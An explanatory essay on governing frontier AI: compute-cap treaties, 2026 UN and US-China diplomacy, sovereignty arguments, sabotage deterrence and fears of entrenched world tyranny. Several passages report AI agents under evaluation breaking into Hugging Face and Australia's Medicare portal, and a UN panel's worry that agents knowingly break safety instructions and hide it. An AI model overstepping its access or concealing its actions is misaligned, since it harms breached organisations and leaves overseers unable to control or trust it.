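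Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would sign first. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so they want every other country to join. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

The treaty would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model:

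- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could do as they liked.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval, could use only methods on an approved list and would have inspectors watching the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's scrutiny begins, and developers have already trained models above that threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had probably passed 10²⁵. The ban would let people keep using these models but not train more on that scale.

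Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need to run continuously for two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cheat would need many more chips to get there faster, and a larger group would be easier to find.

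Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve, so after five years a training run at the legal limit could match one that would need about 240 times as much computation today. Signatories would have to forbid or control research on more efficient chips, on training spread over many sites and on methods that bring superintelligence much closer. Self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other specialised uses would remain legal.

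An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and conduct inspections. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site. Both countries would also keep watch through their own intelligence services, since neither would rely entirely on a shared body. Ansari finds that the technical checks such a treaty most needs are the least developed.

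A country accused of a breach would have five days to answer. If the Council confirmed the breach, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, signatories could freeze assets, restrict trade and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They would have to explain an attack publicly and stop it once the dangerous work had stopped. A signatory could leave with twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and would have to help the others make sure it left without the means to build superintelligence.

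Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues would give both founding powers a veto, which makes it easier for them to join. But if the Council needs consensus to confirm a breach, presumably neither the United States nor China could be found guilty without its own agreement. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat of acting alone. Acheson thought this was always the position when a great power committed a violation.

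Scher and colleagues have a better answer to the question of who disarms first. Both countries would stop at the same limit at the same time, and neither would have to destroy its existing models. They would start with smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and notifying each other of large training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would still give up its lead and that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist. How the halt would end is also an open question, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that researchers have paid it little attention.

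### What people asked for in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach brought these proposals into ordinary diplomacy. On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

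The General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in 2025, and it does roughly the job that Ho and colleagues gave to their commission. The panel found that a real system had met three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

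Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel presented a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. If they are right, national courts could do much of what others want an international agency to do. But courts act after harm has occurred, so they could not help with a harm that nobody survived.

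On the same day, leaders convened by Finland and Norway issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain levels of ability. Such an institution would resemble Ho and colleagues' governance organization, but the leaders did not commit to founding one.

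The declaration had 22 signatures, from the president of the European Commission and the leaders of 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, incorrectly gave the number of countries as 22. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but neither the United States nor China was among them.

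On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same meeting, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Companies could do all of this without giving an outside body the power to stop them.

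Others wanted much more. Aguirre called on every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. Governments could pass such laws without a treaty, though each would then worry about countries that hadn't passed them. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged a ban before another warning shot. He and a colleague had already drafted one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which combined elements of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

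Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The precedents show that governments can create international bodies to manage such risks. Scher and colleagues, who use many of the same precedents, add that a precedent doesn't show that a similar body would work for AI.

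By November the demand for an institution had weakened. Nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The companies promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, even during training. All the signatories promised to work towards a common way of evaluating models and to share warnings of serious incidents. They recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with those warnings.

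China has gone further towards founding an organisation, but of a different kind. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity.

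EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, but was not yet fully operational. Chinese officials say it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in poorer countries. These aims mostly match the work of Ho and colleagues' access body, and none requires the power to inspect a data centre. The two diplomatic groups overlap, since Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and his country is a founding member of WAICO.

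AI now has a scientific panel, a network of national testing institutes and the beginnings of an organisation for sharing its benefits, but nobody has founded a body that would tell a developer to stop. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) expect much to depend on who succeeds the outgoing Secretary-General, António Guterres.

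### Can a narrow mandate stay narrow?

The case for this kind of institution assumes that a body created for one danger will deal only with that danger. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants set out to control one weapon and ended up proposing an authority that would have owned industrial plants around the world. They kept finding more routes to a bomb and would have given the authority the power to close each one, though they had no wish to govern the world.

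The MIRI draft grew in the same way, from a treaty against one technology into one that would supervise a large industry and a branch of science. To limit training, inspectors must know where the chips are, so they must watch the factories. Better methods would let a cheater train with fewer chips, so the treaty must also restrict research. To enforce that, governments must know what thousands or even tens of thousands of researchers are doing, which means interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

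Armed forces make this harder because defence ministries, like companies, can train dangerous models in their own data centres. Exempting military sites from the treaty would lead each side to suspect the other of hiding its work there, but if the treaty covered them, governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of the places they guard most closely.

The purpose of a body founded to prevent extinction could also widen. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might refuse to lift the restrictions until they have dealt with unemployment or the concentration of power.

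Defenders reply that no single organisation has to hold all these powers. The IAEA, the NPT and the treaties that cut American and Russian arsenals were set up separately, and Scher and colleagues expect the parts of their draft to end up in separate agreements. One body could inspect and another could decide on penalties, as the IAEA and the Security Council do. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also expect several linked institutions to govern AI, though they warn that managing the differences between them will be essential.

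Belfield's main precedent, the IAEA, can support either side. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They are now extensive and intrusive, which he counts as success. Its inspectors now look for undeclared nuclear work, but governments agreed to the wider inspections. Although the agency's powers have grown a great deal, it still deals with much the same subject and has never tried to run any country's electricity supply or army.

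That is probably the most that defenders can promise for AI. Limiting an agency to AI would restrain it less than limiting one to uranium, because AI is likely to be part of far more of the economy than uranium ever was. But an AI agency would still have no say over taxes, borders or most of the law, so it would be much narrower than a world government.

The MIRI draft would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block an expansion of the body's powers that went against its interests. Other members could join the discussion if the Council invited them, but they could not vote on the extent of those powers.

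## The case for leaving decisions with sovereign states

Defenders of national sovereignty would leave decisions about dangerous technology with governments that can refuse outside rules. They think states are safer, or at least easier to correct, than an institution that could overrule them, though few think states handle such decisions well. Their three main arguments concern self-government, knowledge and advantage, and someone can accept any one of them without the others.

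### Self-government

In a democracy, people who dislike a law can vote out the government that passed it, but they can't vote out an international agency. A new government that wants to change a treaty also needs the other members' consent. The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin argues in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government therefore depends on sovereignty. A constitution settles who may make law and how citizens can hold lawmakers to account, and an outside body with its own power to make rules bypasses both.

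One example is the American order on large training runs, which President Biden issued in 2023. His opponents campaigned on repealing it, won, and revoked it. To a defender of self-government, this is how elections should work, whatever the merits of the order.

This argument applies only where citizens can remove their rulers, which Chinese citizens can't. The philosopher Michael Walzer's reply is that outsiders should usually presume that a people has the right to work out its own form of government, because nobody else can do it for them. Former colonies have good reason to agree. But Walzer's point is mainly a reason not to invade or govern another country, and a much weaker reason to let that country's rulers build whatever weapons they like.

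### Knowledge

Nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI. The European Union passed a comprehensive law in 2024, China requires providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities, and the US federal government has mostly relied on companies to regulate themselves. If one of these approaches works badly, other countries can see the results and avoid it. A single worldwide rule would spread any mistake to every country and leave none with a different rule for comparison. For example, if every government regulated AI by the amount of compute used in training, they might all miss a dangerous system trained with very little.

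The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic statement of this idea in 1932, when he described American states as laboratories, provided they could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Many national AI rules meet the same condition internationally. For example, a country that bans chatbots from its schools, or allows them everywhere, mostly affects its own pupils. But letting companies train a system they may not be able to control doesn't meet the condition, because a failure would also harm other countries. The argument also depends on governments sharing their results, which an international body could help them do without setting any rules.

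### Advantage

The country with the best AI has more to lose from a treaty than countries with weaker AI. If it complies and a rival cheats, it may end up weaker than if it had never signed. This fear has a precedent in biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning the weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

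The argument depends on the chance of undetected cheating and on how a state's possible loss compares with its possible gain. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a state gains *G* if everyone keeps the agreement and loses *L* if its rival cheats undetected. If the probability of undetected cheating is *p*, the state should sign when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). A state that could lose four times as much as it could gain should therefore sign only if it puts the chance of undetected cheating below 20 per cent. If the loss and the gain were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

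Nobody knows the real numbers, and people's guesses depend on what they expect from AI. Those who think the leading country will be able to control its AI and use it to win wars will put *L* very high. Others expect advanced AI to escape its makers, so they will think *G* is enormous and add that a lead doesn't protect a country from its own runaway system. Much of the apparent dispute about sovereignty is about which of these dangers is greater.

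### The American position

American officials have mostly appealed to self-government and national advantage. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, and said progress would come from free and independent nations.

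Trump repeated the rejection at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, where he called AI oversight a "globalist scheme". He refused to hold back "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. He also said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

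Calling the danger a hoax is a different kind of argument from the other three. If AI posed no serious danger, nobody would need an institution to control it, even one that respected sovereignty. But people who take the danger seriously, including the heads of several American AI companies, can use only the other three arguments.

The Trump administration supports some international checks. In his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. He seems to object to outsiders restricting an industry that the United States leads.

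### What the United States and China have agreed

Three days after Trump's 2026 speech, at the end of a state visit by President Xi, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't refer to the kind of system that Scher and colleagues want to ban. The Chinese version of the announcement calls it an AI dialogue.

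In texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither promised to limit, test or disclose anything. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would have to give the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

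Such a channel could still be useful. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. It did not limit weapons, but it let their leaders clear up misunderstandings quickly. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel so far resembles the hotline, and defining which incidents must be reported would bring it closer to the 1971 agreement.

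It is unclear whether the US-China dialogue on AI met in November as planned. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November". On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical-level conversations were "still a work in progress", with nothing to announce, as Prokerala reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, the talks were still due.

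Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session that month. They may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange, and the promise was loose enough that either side could plausibly claim to have kept it.

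The main result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding about its military use. Bessent described it in more than one way in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would let a machine choose targets in a small operation, or in a large one that a human had already started.

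"Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switches the system on. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is still broader than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it is separate from the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

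The two countries kept competing throughout. A week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but will struggle to take strong action together because they value AI so highly as a means of competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

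### A promise among companies

The US government has left much of the decision to the companies. On 29 September Trump hosted about 20 technology executives and investors at the White House, where company leaders signed a "morally binding" accord that Trump also signed. According to the Star, the signatories included the leaders of six large companies.

The accord encourages companies to put internal controls on model training and to assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, such as the one at Hugging Face. It also encourages them to hire an outside auditor, who would report to an independent committee. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority would receive the reports or impose penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences"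 for companies that broke the accord but didn't say what they would be.

An auditor could still find problems that a company's own staff had missed or kept quiet about, and directors who ignored a written warning might have a harder time defending themselves in court. But a company could skip any of these measures without breaking a law.

The accord also weakens the argument from self-government, because American voters, who can remove a president, have no vote on Meta's board. Congress could give voters more control over such companies by law, without a treaty, so a defender of sovereignty can consistently reject both a global regulator and this accord. Someone who opposes both a global regulator and a national law is defending the freedom of companies, which needs a separate justification.

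### Cooperation without a central authority

States can keep their independence and still cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Swiss and Japanese villages that had looked after common pastures and forests for centuries. The villagers made their own rules, watched each other, and punished repeat offences more heavily than first ones. They didn't sell the land to private owners or wait for a central government to take over.

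Ostrom called a system "polycentric" if it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent but took each other into account. Her research on American police forces suggested that the best size depends on the job. Small departments patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories worked better when several departments shared them. She later argued that cities, companies and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, though she warned that some would take advantage of others' efforts.

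The villagers Ostrom studied had advantages that rival states lack. They could see who had put too many cows on the pasture, they expected to live beside each other for decades, and one greedy family could not destroy the whole village. A government can't easily see what AI systems a rival is training in a data centre. If a single mistake could be fatal, light punishment for a first offence would be useless.

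Robert Keohane and David Victor applied a similar idea to international agreements in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely connected set of agreements and organisations that deal with parts of the same problem, none of which has authority over the others. They argued that governments with such different interests were unlikely to agree on one comprehensive climate treaty, and that a looser set of arrangements could adapt more easily. AI governance already looks like this, with its scientific panel, testing institutes, declarations and rival organisations.

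Keohane and Victor thought that some regime complexes do not work well. If the institutions in a complex conflict, a state can choose the forum with the least demanding rules. A complex can also cover many subjects but lack the most important power, which for AI may be the power to stop a dangerous training run.

A club of willing states can act faster, because only its members have to agree. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus explained how a club might also attract reluctant countries. In his model of a climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Without the tariff, countries prefer to stay out and benefit from other countries' emission cuts, and the club dissolves. If the carbon price is modest, a tariff of a few per cent is enough to make most countries join.

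The United States has formed a club for AI, though for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 officials announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The members include India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. They will set up five working groups to protect AI supply chains and infrastructure, with no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). This may protect valuable technology from theft, but it won't make AI models safer to use.

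China's foreign ministry replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles on AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A club that leaves out China can't control what Chinese companies build unless China wants something the club can withhold. Chips are the obvious candidate, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, the threat of exclusion may be powerful now but weaken as China catches up.

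### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher way for rivals to restrain each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to building an AI that could dominate the world, its rivals would face disaster whether that country kept or lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it was finished.

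Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the major AI powers are already roughly in a position where rivals would sabotage any government's bid for dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If those failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, or bomb the data centre itself. A government that expected this would see little point in racing for dominance. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter.

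A state's lead in AI is worth less if rivals will wreck its project before it can benefit. The state would then give up less by accepting a limit, which weakens the argument for refusing limits to protect an advantage.

Nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison in one important respect, because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everybody would notice. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the rival finishes, so it must judge how close the rival is from incomplete intelligence. AI progress is gradual and gives no obvious signal that somebody has crossed the line. Sabotage is useless if it comes too late, but a state that acts too early attacks a country that may have been training an ordinary model. The victim might also treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

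Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise some of these problems. They suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and perhaps allow some inspection. All three measures would work better with an agreement between the rivals. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also allows attacks as a last resort, but with a limit agreed in advance, which should make a mistaken war less likely. But deterrence can work even between countries that refuse to sign any agreement.

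### Is a treaty a loss of sovereignty?

Critics of the case for sovereignty often reply that a state uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view in 1923. Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open, but Germany argued that this could not override its right to remain neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. The court disagreed, ruling that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

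The principle is sensible, but Germany had signed the treaty after losing a war, with the victors threatening to invade. The reply is convincing only if a state can realistically refuse to sign. Small countries that would lose access to advanced chips unless they joined an AI treaty might feel they had little choice.

A state also needs to know what it is agreeing to and to be able to leave. The United Kingdom's departure from the European Union in 2020 showed that a country can leave a demanding arrangement, though at considerable cost. Joining an agency that could expand its own powers, or a treaty with no right of withdrawal, would be much harder to defend as an exercise of sovereignty. This creates a dilemma for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, because the easier it is to leave, the less it protects everyone else.

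Even when the reply succeeds, it answers only the argument from self-government. A state can freely sign a treaty that imposes a bad rule on the whole world, or one that its rival is already breaking, so defenders of the treaty would still have to answer the arguments from knowledge and advantage.

### People who have no vote

Another reply is that self-government covers only a people's own affairs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. Australians had no vote in the United States, which regulates OpenAI. If American voters may object to foreigners making rules for them, Australians may object to American decisions that put their health system at risk.

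This reply is strongest when the harm is serious, crosses borders and can't be put right afterwards. It is a weak argument against letting each country set its own rules on chatbots in schools or on who pays when a self-driving car crashes.

Harm that crosses borders does not always require a worldwide institution. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The two governments referred the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, which awarded damages and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. The case took many years, but the delay was tolerable because the farmers could still be compensated. If a danger could kill the claimants, somebody has to have a say before the harm occurs.

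Who that should be is a harder question. Australians would have no vote on the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, either.

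## The fear that a global authority would entrench its power

An authority strong enough to stop every country from building a dangerous technology might also be strong enough to prevent its own removal. If it became a tyranny that nobody could end, that would itself be an existential catastrophe, which the authority was created to prevent.

Kant warned against universal despotism in the *First Supplement* to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He thought that independent neighbouring states live in a condition of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting, but he preferred even that condition to merging them under one power. He wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so "a soulless despotism falls into anarchy after stifling the seeds of the good". He wanted peace to come from a balance between lively, competing nations.

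Kant was objecting to a universal monarchy. His highest political ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He settled for a voluntary federation because he thought a world republic was unattainable. His point about distance would apply to a world republic too, though modern communications have made it much weaker.

Kant predicted that a world despotism would eventually collapse. If a world tyranny collapsed after a century, humanity could recover. Anyone who thinks such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe therefore has to explain why it would last.

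### Why past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were bound to fail or could have survived with better planning. Totalitarian governments try to remake their subjects' beliefs and behaviour, while ordinary dictatorships mostly seek obedience. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long.

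Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. Caplan sees no serious opposition to Hitler inside Germany and thinks he would have ruled for life if he had pursued a less aggressive foreign policy.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the systems they left behind. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes, because Communist rule was very secure even while millions were starving. He argues that the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

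They lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw this most clearly because they had the most contact with foreigners. A regime could shield its future leaders from this influence by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it would fall behind in technology until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk.

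A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. It would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would have no better-run country to envy. It could stop innovating without falling behind anyone.

A global authority would still have to replace its leaders, and Caplan thinks technology could make that safer for the regime. Brain scans or genetic tests for independent thinking could keep secret sceptics out of the leadership, and drugs that extended life could keep the same dictator in office indefinitely. He considers screening leaders a greater danger than better surveillance of the public, which he doesn't expect to matter much because the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan accepts that technology can also help the opposition, as photocopiers and fax machines did in the Soviet bloc.

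He then estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
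| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan calls these numbers guesswork. The fall from 25 per cent to 0.1 per cent is less informative than it looks, because a world government can hardly exist if the number of countries never falls. The chance of a totalitarian one is then tiny almost by definition. The estimate also leaves out a world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, which Caplan considers fairly stable too.

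The figures are also hard to reconcile. If a single world state would bring a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, and the overall chance is 5 per cent, the chance of a single world state is at most 20 per cent. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Perhaps he means a union whose members would still count as countries. Otherwise his overall figure should be above 12 per cent.

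His account of why tyrannies end is more useful than his numbers. It rests on very few cases, and he treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. But the outside world was plausibly important in every case he discusses.

### Nowhere else to live

A world state would also leave people with nowhere to emigrate. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who favours nearly open borders and detests nationalism, opposes a world state for this reason. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), he argues that emigration is often a better form of political choice than voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, while people choosing a country to live in have good reason to learn about it first because the decision will change their lives.

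Moving between provinces of a world state could be easier than moving between countries is now. Somin accepts this but points out that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. A bigger weakness in his argument is that most people can't emigrate freely today, and some of the worst governments forbid their people to leave. Losing the option to emigrate would most hurt those who can now escape, and those who stay but whose government treats them better because it fears losing them.

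Somin doesn't trust a federal constitution to prevent abuse. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. He also argues that even a small yearly risk adds up, and imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship would be 63 per cent. Somin puts it at 37 per cent, and repeats that figure in a later version for the Cato Institute, but 37 per cent is the chance that democracy survives (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The 1 per cent is only an illustration. He guesses that the chance of full totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world state is far below 50 per cent.

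He extends the warning to strong institutions that stop short of world government, since voters might not notice them turning into one. But these institutions would remove fewer choices than a world government would. Under a treaty on AI training, nobody could move to a country that allowed unlimited training runs, but people could still move for lower taxes or freer speech.

### Fear as a route to power

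None of this explains why countries would submit to a world state. Caplan suggests that exaggerated fears of disaster could persuade them. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has developed a theory centred on this idea.

In an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Thiel discussed the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, as a possible ruler of a one-world state. Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson wrote stories about such a ruler in the early 1900s, but Thiel complains that neither explained how the ruler could win power. He thinks the weapons people acquired in 1945 provide the explanation, because they are terrible enough to make people accept almost any protection. In his account, the ruler would talk about Armageddon all the time and promise "peace and safety".

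Thiel criticizes calls for global governance, citing a 1946 film with the message "one world or none" and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objects that a world state would have "no outside left" to check it, and that stopping people from building dangerous AI might mean monitoring every keystroke. He takes nuclear war and other catastrophes seriously and wants people to look for a way to avoid both destruction and tyranny. But he thinks they should worry more about tyranny, because hardly anyone does. That neglect is a reason to study the risk of tyranny more, but it doesn't make tyranny more likely.

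Thiel has since applied the theory to particular people, calling climate activists such as Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and pairing her with the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that the theory condemns everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. He adds that it prevents debate, since nobody can calmly discuss how to design a rule with someone who thinks the regulators are serving the Antichrist. The second objection is stronger, because Thiel's financial interests are a reason to check his argument carefully but don't refute it.

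The history since 1945 is mixed evidence for him. Fear of nuclear war was intense in 1946, yet the Baruch Plan failed, and frightened governments built their own bombs. So far, fear of catastrophe has helped national tyrants more than anyone trying to unite the world. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, for example, Hitler's government used the fear of a Communist uprising to suspend civil liberties.

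### How AI could keep a regime in power

Every dictator so far has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

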